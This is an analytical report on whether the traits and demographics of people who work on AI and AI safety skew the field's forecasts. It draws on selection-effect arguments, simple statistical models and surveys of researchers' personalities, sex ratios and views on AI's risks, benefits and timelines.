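# How the personalities drawn to AI work shape the field's picture of the future

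## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Most public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who work on it. Researchers, company leaders and safety specialists answer the surveys, predict the dates and write the scenarios, which are connected accounts of how the future could unfold. They chose this work, and they may have differed from other people before they entered the field. An old worry is that if hopeful people are more likely to go into AI, the field's forecasts will lean towards hope whatever the evidence.

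In this report, insiders are people who work on AI or on AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI, especially from very capable future systems. Outsiders are everyone else. A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels or acts, such as optimism or openness to ideas. A selection effect is a difference between a group and other people that comes from who joins or stays, not from how membership changes them. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction across many forecasts. A group can have unusual traits without its forecasts being biased.

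Techno-optimism is the expectation that technology will advance fast, do mostly good, or both. A person can easily expect one without the other. Writers on AI forecasts often call people optimistic just for predicting an early date, so someone who expects human-level AI to arrive in 2030 and kill everybody counts as an optimist. This report treats expectations about speed and benefit separately.

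A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but definitions vary and the wording matters a great deal. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts that 69-year difference among the effects of framing. It also notes that a person can expect AGI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. Anyone comparing two groups of forecasters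 therefore needs to check that both had the same event in mind.

### An argument from 2015

The fullest statement of the worry is *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies how AI may develop. The group argues that a person's timeline depends on what they know about AI and on factors partly independent of that knowledge, such as general optimism and an understanding of technological history. People who start out more hopeful about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field. Within the field, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI, so AGI specialists have been selected for optimism twice. Their forecasts should therefore be earlier than those of people who were picked at random and became equally well informed. AI Impacts limits the argument to forecasts that rest on personal judgement,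 since explicit procedures can be checked, but it says most AI forecasts do rest on judgement.

The page is undated, but the argument was in circulation by 24 May 2015, when Grace (2015) set it out in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, last updated on 4 June 2015, also summarizes it. The argument is therefore more than seven years older than ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues still cite it in 2026 as a reason for caution about expert surveys.

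AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. AI Impacts read each prediction as naming the first year in which human-level AI was more likely than not, and sorted the predictors into four groups. The paper gives the groups' medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI |
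|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The two larger groups' dates are 18 years apart, which is the "two decades" in the argument. About 85 per cent of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median researcher in the rest of AI. The gap to the "others" is much wider, but it is based on six people.

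This evidence is thin, because Grace describes the sorting as quick and imprecise. A colleague did it from personal knowledge and some Googling, and probably knew some of the predictions beforehand. Grace also suspects that the colleague may have filed people under "futurist" partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology, which would make that group's early dates circular evidence. There is also contrary evidence from a separate survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which AI Impacts found little difference between the views of computer scientists and those of academics in other subjects.

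Even if the gap is real, AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain it, since AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to know things others haven't heard yet. They may also commit the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take. Grace tried to distinguish these explanations from selection by the shape of the forecast curves. The planning fallacy should make AGI researchers' predicted waiting times a fixed fraction of everyone else's. Selection should leave a group whose forecasts look like the early end of AI researchers' forecasts. Expertise might produce a narrower range of forecasts, or certain dates that no well-informed person would name. All three patterns roughly fitted the data, so the comparison didn't show which explanation was right, though Grace found it hard to imagine that selection accounted for none of the gap.

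AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' forecasts as an upper limit on the size of the selection effect. By this measure, selection explains at most the two decades between AGI researchers and AI researchers, plus several more decades between AI researchers and others. But if knowing more about AI makes people more cautious, expertise offsets part of the selection effect, so the true effect is larger than the visible gap.

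### Who joins and who answers

A second filter affects which predictions get published, and it can skew the published dates early even if the field is perfectly balanced. AI Impacts (2015) illustrates this with ten imaginary authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so the later predictions go unrecorded.

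Surveys reduce this problem but do not remove it. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) worried that sceptics would throw the questionnaire away. One conference speaker did refuse to take part, calling the questionnaire "biased" and any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom therefore sent personal emails to 28 non-respondents from two of their groups, pressing them to reply, and three did. Two gave earlier dates than their group's mean and median, and the third gave a date between those figures. This is mildly reassuring, but the other 25, whose views we would like to know, still did not reply. Müller and Bostrom did not pursue non-respondents among the attendees of AGI conferences, whom they assumed already leaned towards early dates.

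Survey respondents seem to underestimate the selection effect. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computer systems with experiences of their own, asked AI research and policy experts to guess their own group's median probability that such minds will exist by 2040. Their average guess was 32 per cent, but the actual median was 50 per cent. One explanation the paper considers is that the sample over-represented people with short timelines and that participants failed to allow for this.

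### Four links

Taken strictly, the claim that personality biases the field's forecasts needs four things to be true at once:

1. Insiders differ from outsiders in their traits.
2. Those traits predict what a person expects from AI.
3. Knowledge does not explain the connection.
4. The expectations prove wrong, in the direction the traits would lead one to predict.

Questionnaires can show whether insiders have unusual traits. This is the easiest of the four claims to establish, but it proves the least. Insiders might be younger and more open to ideas than other people without either difference affecting their AI timelines. To show that a trait matters, a researcher has to find that people with more of it expect something different from AI, preferably by comparing people who do the same job.

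Knowledge could explain even a firm connection between temperament and views of the future, because curious people read more and may be persuaded by what they read. A clean test would compare people who know equally much but differ in temperament, or record people's expectations before and after they joined the field. The MIRI collection doesn't allow either test.

A group can hold its views because its members have unusual personalities and still be right. Only events can settle whether it is, and every median date in the table above is still in the future, so the test has to use narrower forecasts that have already come due. Even if the field's dates turn out to be too early, that alone won't show that personality was the cause, because the planning fallacy or a sales pitch would produce the same error in people of average temperament.

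### How large could the effect be?

In a simple model, each person's forecast is the date that the available knowledge supports, plus or minus some years that depend on the person's disposition. Suppose these shifts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 years. If the knowledge supports 2060, about two-thirds of equally informed people will name a year between 2045 and 2075.

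Now consider what happens if only people whose disposition lies more than one standard deviation towards "early" join the field. They are about 16 per cent of the population. The mean of this tail is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people beyond it, 0.242 / 0.159, or about 1.53 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 15 years, the field's average forecast is 23 years early, at 2037, although nobody in it knows less than anyone outside. The 84 per cent who stayed out average about 2064, only four years late. AI Impacts relies on the same arithmetic when it places most of the bias in the smaller group, which works only if the population as a whole is right on average.

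Pay, mathematical talent and good teachers influence career choice, as well as disposition towards AI. Suppose, then, that entry depends on an overall score, the top 16 per cent are admitted, and disposition correlates with the score at 0.3. The shift falls from 23 years to about 7 (0.3 × 23), and the gap between insiders and outsiders falls from 27 years to 8.

We can run the model backwards to find the correlation that the two-decade claim requires. For selection alone to open a gap of 18 years under these assumptions, disposition would have to correlate with entry into the field at about 0.66, which is high for a career choice, since so many other things influence it. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the required correlation drops to 0.33. Published dates for human-level AI range over a century or so, but nobody knows how much of that spread is due to temperament. A bias of decades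 is therefore possible, but only with strong sorting or very wide differences in disposition.

### When selection picks the people who are right

This can happen even when everyone is rational. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004), an economics paper, shows that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to overrate whatever they choose, because they are more likely to choose an option whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to experts. People come across different evidence, partly by luck, and those whose evidence favours a field's premises have more reason to enter it. The essay cites a survey in which 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all the philosophers surveyed. A reader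 objected that fully rational people with the same starting assumptions would share their evidence until they agreed, which would remove the effect. That is true in theory, but, as the essay's author replied, researchers would have to tell each other everything faster than they learned anything new.

But if evidence draws people in, selection can also favour those who read the evidence well. Suppose that, out of a thousand people, a hundred are good at reading technical trends and correctly predict when human-level AI will arrive. The other nine hundred guess from vague impressions, and their guesses average fifty years away, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Anyone who expects it within thirty years joins the field.

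Suppose the correct forecast is twenty years. All 100 good readers join the field, along with 82 of the others, whose disposition happens to lead them there. Good readers then make up 10 per cent of the population but 55 per cent of the field. The field's average forecast is 21 years, only one year off, while the average forecast outside the field is more than thirty years too late.

If the true figure is instead fifty years, the people who read the evidence well forecast fifty and don't join the field. Only the other 82 join, and their forecasts average 23 years, 27 years too early.

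A survey would give almost the same results in both worlds, with enthusiasts expecting AI in a little over twenty years and the public expecting it in about fifty. Even a large, well-measured gap between groups therefore cannot establish a bias by itself.

### Builders, safety researchers and forecasters

"The field" also groups together people who joined it for different reasons. People who build AI are likely to expect it to arrive soon and be beneficial, since otherwise they would probably build something else. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says company leaders are obviously selected for bullishness and have an interest in hype, but also that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

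Safety researchers have similar reason to expect AI soon, since people who think it is far off have little reason to change jobs now. On whether AI does good, selection works in the opposite direction, favouring people who take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Philip Trammell's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how this can happen without any individual being biased. People hear a case in stages and leave at the first stage that fails to convince them. If there are five stages and each persuades four in five of the people who hear it, about a third of the audience reaches the end, and everyone who knows the whole argument believes it. Every doubter left over a step that most people accept, so each one looks mistaken to the believers. One reader replied that they had instead been persuaded by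 following the critics for years and finding that their replies missed the main points. That is real evidence, but it comes from believers judging their critics' replies.

Averaging the forecasts of builders and safety researchers might therefore cancel some of their bias about whether AI turns out well, but it would not reduce their bias about when advanced AI will arrive.

Professional forecasters are also a selected group, though they may look neutral. Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. In 2022 a panel of 33 of them gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, put the chance at about 28 per cent by 2030, on the same definition. 80,000 Hours suspects that the earlier date reflects selection for interest in AI,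 but ChatGPT was released between the two estimates, and Samotsvety had also learned more about the subject. Selection could also have made the superforecasters' estimate too late, because forecasters who became convinced that AI was close and dangerous may well have left to work on it, leaving a panel of those who were not convinced.

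## Who works on AI, and what are they like?

Several surveys find that people who work on AI are mostly men, mostly young and very highly educated. Much less is known about their personalities. The most detailed evidence comes from one survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nobody has a complete list of people who work on AI, so each survey team has to compile its own or appeal for volunteers, and most people it contacts never reply.

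### Authors and conference speakers

The largest survey is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team, based at University College London, collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. The papers had 165,226 authors, and in the summer of 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The analysis uses answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited.

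Of these, 81 per cent were men and 18 per cent women. Most (71 per cent) had PhDs, and another 22 per cent had some other graduate degree. The sample is broader than the phrase "AI researchers" suggests, since it includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. About 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, although the team had chosen arXiv partly because company researchers use it.

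For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compiled a list of authors and speakers from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to a summit on AI in finance. The first 600 invitations brought so few replies that Pew paused the survey until the academic year began, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card, which it then offered to everyone. A total of 1,013 experts living in the United States answered, a response rate of 12 per cent.

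Seventy-four per cent of them were men and 21 per cent were women. Half described themselves as Asian, 32 per cent as White and 2 per cent as Black. Forty per cent were under 30 and only 15 per cent were 45 or older, in large part because 40 per cent were still students. Students write a large share of AI papers, but they rarely run laboratories or advise governments, so the people whose forecasts reach the public are probably older than the respondents. McClain and colleagues also warn that they did not design the survey to measure the make-up of the AI workforce. For instance, they deliberately included conferences on ethics and fairness, which may have raised the share of women.

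### Risk experts and newcomers to AI safety

AI safety is a much smaller field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 600 full-time posts in technical research and 500 in other work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The total is less than one post for every hundred authors on the London team's list. At least 700 of the 1,100 posts did not exist three years earlier, so we can learn a good deal about who is in the field from the people now entering it.

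For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 established experts on AI risk from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. They recruited experts from their own database, through referrals and professional networks, and through a self-nomination form. They could track responses for only some of these routes, through which 163 of the 826 people invited (20 per cent) took part. The panel was 68 per cent male and 26 per cent female. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

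Training programmes have better records, because applicants fill in a form. MATS is a research fellowship that places about 120 people per round with AI safety mentors. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people among applicants for summer 2026. Women made up 31 per cent of those counted, up from 24 per cent three rounds earlier. About 8.3 per cent of the men and 7.0 per cent of the women met the mentors' standard, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the imbalance at MATS therefore arises before anybody reads an application. However, the gender of more than a third of the applicants is missing, since MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives a total of 2,210 completed applications for that round.

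ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, had 571 applications for its summer 2026 session. Seven of the 26 people who finished were women, compared with ten of 29 in the session before.

| Group | Coverage | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors worldwide, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4.3% of those invited | 18% |
| AI experts in the US, 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | 12% response | 21% |
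| AI risk experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | 20% response where tracked | 26% |
| Applicants to MATS, summer 2026 | 62% of applications | 31% |
| Participants in ARENA, summer 2026 | All 26 who finished | 27% |

Women are a minority in every row, but they make up a larger share of risk experts and newcomers to safety than of AI authors. The groups also differ in age and country, so the table can't show that safety work itself attracts more women.

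### What did they study?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people in AI or AI safety studied history, another humanities subject or a social science. The surveys above record people's level of education but not what they studied. Saeri and colleagues did ask their panel about areas of expertise, and 155 of the 272 claimed knowledge of failures of governance, but a lawyer, a political scientist and a self-taught programmer could all make that claim.

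Even the figures on degree level are patchy. In the MATS round before the latest, 28 per cent of applicants had or were taking a doctorate, 36 per cent a master's and 35 per cent a bachelor's. For summer 2026 the doctoral share drops to 8 per cent, but the listed categories add up to only 75 per cent, so missing records may explain much of the fall. In a MATS survey of former fellows, 20 per cent had a PhD. Newcomers to safety therefore appear less likely to have a doctorate than the authors in the London survey, as one would expect of people earlier in their careers.

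The programmes' entry requirements give some idea of which subjects people come from. ARENA selects for technical ability, especially in Python programming, and for how likely candidates are to go into safety work. Its 2026 participants came from fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, says mentors often look for people from computer science, mathematics, physics or biology, or, for policy projects, from law, international relations, political science or economics. SPAR doesn't mention history or the other humanities, though it gives these fields only as examples and encourages people from other backgrounds to apply.

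MATS goes further and scores relevance numerically. In its track for experimental research, a language model grades applicants by a formula that gives research skills 50 per cent of the marks, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. It then multiplies the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience is to the projects they want to join. Someone with perfect research skills from a distant field loses 20 marks out of 100, more than soft skills are worth in total. A historian would have a hard time getting into this track, but the formula is a reasonable way to find people who can run experiments on AI systems, and MATS has separate tracks for policy and governance.

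### The AE Studio survey

The survey of alignment researchers' personalities comes from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. AE Studio promised to give $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Its listed donations total $3,720, which implies 93 eligible responses, but Berg and colleagues describe about 125 researchers. They mostly kept the full sample and say that stricter inclusion rules did not change the key results.

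Most respondents were under 30. About 40 per cent had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18 per cent said they helped lead an alignment organisation. About 55 per cent called themselves politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one.

That last ratio seems inconsistent with the figures from the training programmes. If a quarter of alignment researchers were women, a random sample of 125 would contain about 31 women, give or take five. AE Studio's sample had about a dozen. Either working researchers in 2024 were far more male than the people who have since applied to MATS, or LessWrong reaches a more male part of the field. If the forum skews the sample by sex, it may also skew it by temperament. For example, if one alignment researcher in ten were unusually anxious, and anxious people were three times as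 likely to fill in a long questionnaire about themselves, they would make up a quarter of the replies.

The **Big Five** is the most widely used model of personality in psychology. People rate how well short descriptions fit them, and their answers are used to score them on five traits. Openness is interest in new ideas and experiences. Conscientiousness covers being organised, thorough and reliable. Extraversion covers being sociable, energetic and assertive. Agreeableness is a tendency to be cooperative and kind. Neuroticism is sensitivity to stress and negative emotion, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

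The alignment researchers scored significantly higher than a general sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism and the smallest on extraversion. Berg and colleagues report no such gap for agreeableness. They took the general sample from the paper that validated the questionnaire and did not match it to the researchers by age, sex or education. Young adults tend to score higher on neuroticism than older people, and men lower than women, so a young, heavily male group could score higher or lower than the general sample for reasons unrelated to AI.

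AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. None of them did technical alignment work, most were over 30, and there were only about two men for each woman. Yet *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that both they and the alignment researchers scored higher than the general sample on the same four traits. So those traits don't distinguish alignment researchers from the wider circle of people who read and write on these forums. The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

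The **moral foundations** questionnaire measures what matters most to people when they judge right and wrong. AE Studio used a version with three scores: traditionalism (loyalty, authority and social stability), compassion (care for the vulnerable, and fairness) and liberty (freedom from interference, especially by government). Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their liberty scores formed roughly a bell curve, leaning slightly towards valuing liberty. The effective altruists valued compassion more than the alignment researchers did and leaned away from liberty.

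In a time-discounting task, people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. Psychologists usually summarise the answers with the formula V = A / (1 + kD), where V is what a delayed payment is worth today, A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. Someone who values $50 today and $80 in 60 days equally has a k of 0.01, because 80 / (1 + 0.01 × 60) = 50. More than 70 per cent of the alignment researchers had extremely low values of k, which Berg and colleagues think fits people who care about the long-term future. But waiting two months for $80 is very different from caring about the next century, and people with comfortable incomes can afford to wait.

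**Risk-taking.** The General Risk Propensity Scale measures how far people agree with statements about their willingness to take risks. Most respondents scored in the middle, with a slight lean towards caution, and fewer than 15 per cent showed a strong taste for risk. Berg and colleagues give no figures for the general public on this scale, so the result doesn't show whether alignment researchers are more cautious than other people.

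**Optimism.** The survey also measured optimism as a trait, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". Berg and colleagues found a small group of extreme optimists among the people who led alignment organisations. Only about 22 of the 125 respondents (18 per cent) were leaders, so a handful of people could account for this. The finding is still plausible, since starting an organisation takes some confidence that the effort will pay off, and pessimists may never try. The statements concern life in general, so an optimistic leader may still think that AI will probably end badly.

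### Where the stereotype fails

Apart from the optimistic leaders, the alignment researchers in this survey don't fit the common picture of people in AI as bold, optimistic enthusiasts who prefer grand theories to evidence.

High neuroticism is the trait that most clearly sets people in AI safety apart. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws them to the work. If so, in selecting for concern about existential risk, the field is partly selecting for temperament. But spending every day on the possible end of humanity might also make anyone more anxious. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

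Their taste in research is also more practical than the stereotype suggests. When AE Studio asked which kinds of alignment work were promising, respondents most favoured evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. Practical methods for changing the behaviour of existing models ranked next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment, and theoretical work ranked last. AE Studio had no motive to skew this result, since it favours neglected approaches and expects most of its own to fall into the unpopular theoretical group.

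This ranking is a judgement about what is useful, not a personality trait. A person can love abstract argument and still think that experiments are the better use of the next five years. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability appeal to people partly because they bring quick, measurable and prestigious results.

Researchers in the field seem to believe some of the stereotypes themselves. Respondents overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence and underestimated how much they valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. More than 55 per cent wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, but they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea.

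Berg and colleagues describe the project as exploratory, ask others to repeat it with a narrower focus, and have published the anonymised data. No replication seems to have appeared. The trait results come from one sample, recruited mainly from one forum, so they are best treated as leads for further study.

### How different are they from other scientists?

The general public may be the wrong comparison, since any group of researchers differs from it. Feist (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, translated decades of earlier studies into Big Five terms. Scientists were more conscientious than non-scientists, and highly creative scientists were more open to experience than less creative ones. The alignment researchers' high scores on these two traits are therefore roughly what we would expect from researchers in any subject, and give no reason to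 think that AI safety attracts a special type.

The AE Studio sample departs from the usual pattern for scientists on both neuroticism and extraversion. *The Psychology of Science*, a review by Feist and Gorman (1998), described scientists as typically introverted and emotionally stable. Alignment may attract a different kind of researcher, but the difference could also come from the comparison sample, the forum, or the habit of judging oneself against the people nearby. A programmer surrounded by quiet programmers, for example, may sincerely tick "outgoing". Giving the same questionnaire to machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety would help to settle the question.

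Research on interests may also help explain the shortage of women. Su, Rounds and Armstrong (2009), in *Men and Things, Women and People*, pooled interest questionnaires from about half a million people. On average, men leaned more towards working with things and women towards working with people, by 0.93 standard deviations, a very large gap for psychology. The gap was 1.11 for interest in engineering but only 0.34 for interest in mathematics.

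Gaps of this size can leave a field with far more men than women. Suppose that interest follows a bell curve within each sex, and that everyone more than one standard deviation above the midpoint between the male and female averages enters the field. With a gap of 0.93, about 30 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women qualify, so the field is 81 per cent male. With the smaller gap for mathematics, it is 63 per cent male. If the cutoff is two standard deviations instead, the field with the larger gap is 90 per cent male.

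The first of these results matches the share of men in the London survey only by coincidence, because the height of the bar is arbitrary. Discouragement at school, hiring practices or an unwelcoming workplace could produce the same ratio even if men and women had the same interests. Nobody seems to have given AI researchers one of these interest questionnaires, so the explanation based on interests remains a guess. An interest in things also doesn't imply coldness towards people, as the alignment researchers' high scores on compassion illustrate.

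### The people who build the most advanced models

The largest gap in this evidence concerns the staff of frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems. Nobody seems to have published a personality survey of them. Few of them appear even in the surveys of experts. Only nine members of Saeri and colleagues' panel said they worked for a frontier AI company. Among Pew's experts, 21 per cent worked for a private business of any kind. In the London survey, industry and government together made up 23 per cent.

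AE Studio received answers from at least one person each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But these respondents were alignment researchers who read LessWrong, and a company's safety staff may differ a good deal from the colleagues who train its models, raise its money or sell its products. The builders therefore may not share the sample's high neuroticism or its modest taste for risk. Optimists may well be the ones building AI, but so far the evidence for this is what a few prominent executives say in public, which may reflect their interest in hype.

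## Do traits and background predict what people expect from AI?

Among AI experts, sex and the part of the world where they studied both predict expectations of AI quite strongly. Whether temperament does too is harder to judge, because the large surveys of AI researchers focus on sex, country and career and include little about personality. We can still use them to estimate how much the make-up of the field might affect its views, and Pew's survey has enough detail to calculate this for sex.

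### Men and women in the Pew survey

*Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the Pew Research Center report by McClain and colleagues, gives the share of people who expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 63% | 36% | 56% |
| US adults | 22% | 12% | 17% |

The 27-point gap between male and female experts is too large to be chance. Roughly 750 men and 210 women answered, so the gap has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Men were also more hopeful about AI's effect on schools (68 per cent against 42), the environment (43 against 18) and medical care (89 against 72). But only 23 per cent of the women expected a negative effect on the country, while 36 per cent expected equal amounts of good and bad.

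Any difference in where men and women in AI work can't explain much of the gap between them. Among experts at private companies, 63 per cent were positive, compared with 55 per cent at universities. Even if every man in the sample worked for a company and every woman for a university, that would account for only eight of the 27 points. Research subject could matter more, since someone who studies how hiring software discriminates, for example, sees a lot of AI going wrong. The chapter doesn't compare men and women who work on the same subject.

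About a sixth of the gap in optimism between experts and the public comes from the field being mostly male. If the sample had contained equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50 per cent, the average of 63 for men and 36 for women. The gap with the public would then have shrunk from 39 points to about 32.5.

If the public instead had the experts' ratio of men to women, nearly four to one, its figure would rise from 17 to about 20 per cent, closing only three of the 39 points. This is even less than in the first calculation because sex makes less difference among the public than among experts. Either way, most of the gap has some other source. Female experts were more positive than men in the general public, so whatever makes experts hopeful affects both sexes.

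### Hopeful about medicine, gloomy about elections

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about some effects of AI but not others, which suggests that a sunnier disposition alone doesn't explain their optimism. Pew Research Center found that 84 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, against 44 per cent of the public. For how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 per cent. Only 11 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public expected a positive effect on elections, and more experts than members of the public expected harm (61 per cent against 50). Experts were also more likely to predict fewer jobs for truck drivers and lawyers.

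The US public was more inclined than the experts to expect AI to think for itself within 20 years. Forty per cent of US adults thought this likely, whereas 48 per cent of the experts thought it unlikely. In this survey, the experts' optimism was more about AI's benefits than about how soon it would advance.

The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern. In it, 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public in a British government survey. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public. Yet when asked to pick likely harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92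 countries and answered a year later than the public, though those based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

So researchers see more benefit than the public does, but not less harm. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different method. Bao, Calice and Brossard used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41 per cent, was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. A further 21 per cent of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 per cent of the public.

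Optimism alone does not easily explain why some scientists rate both the benefits and the risks of AI as high, because an optimistic temperament should raise the expected benefits and lower the expected risks. These scientists may just think that AI matters a great deal, as one would expect of people who chose to make it their career.

One result hints at a more self-serving pattern. When the London team asked researchers to name their greatest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which put the blame on the people who use AI rather than the people who make it. Smaller numbers worried about the technology itself or the companies behind it. However, two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world effects, so they were not trying to escape blame altogether.

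### How many researchers fear extinction?

The London team hand-coded 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) and jobs (7) were more common. The team kept separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety, but these and existential risk together account for at most 12 per cent of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology, and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence.

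In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put it at at least 10 per cent.

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher who sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction some day may still worry most about fake videos before the next election. A survey that asks only for the greatest worry misses everyone who ranks extinction second. Asking for a probability can overstate concern, because people who have never considered the question must give a number, and few of them will choose one as low as 0.01 per cent.

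The wording of a question also matters. Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen groups of respondents one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

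Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways those advances could lead to extinction. Yet the respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The estimates show that many respondents take the danger seriously, but they are a poor guide to its size.

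Answers about timing depend just as much on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half estimated the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. Respondents were again assigned to the groups at random, so traits and training can't explain the difference.

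### The dispute between the survey teams

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. In their view, the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied the researchers' opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints from some of the people AI Impacts invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed written from a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics specialist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that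 the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses who answered. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, against 4 per cent for the London survey, which also discarded about a fifth of its completed questionnaires. AI Impacts paid people $50 and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent reached the end. If the questions about extinction had repelled sceptics, more people should have dropped out on reaching them.

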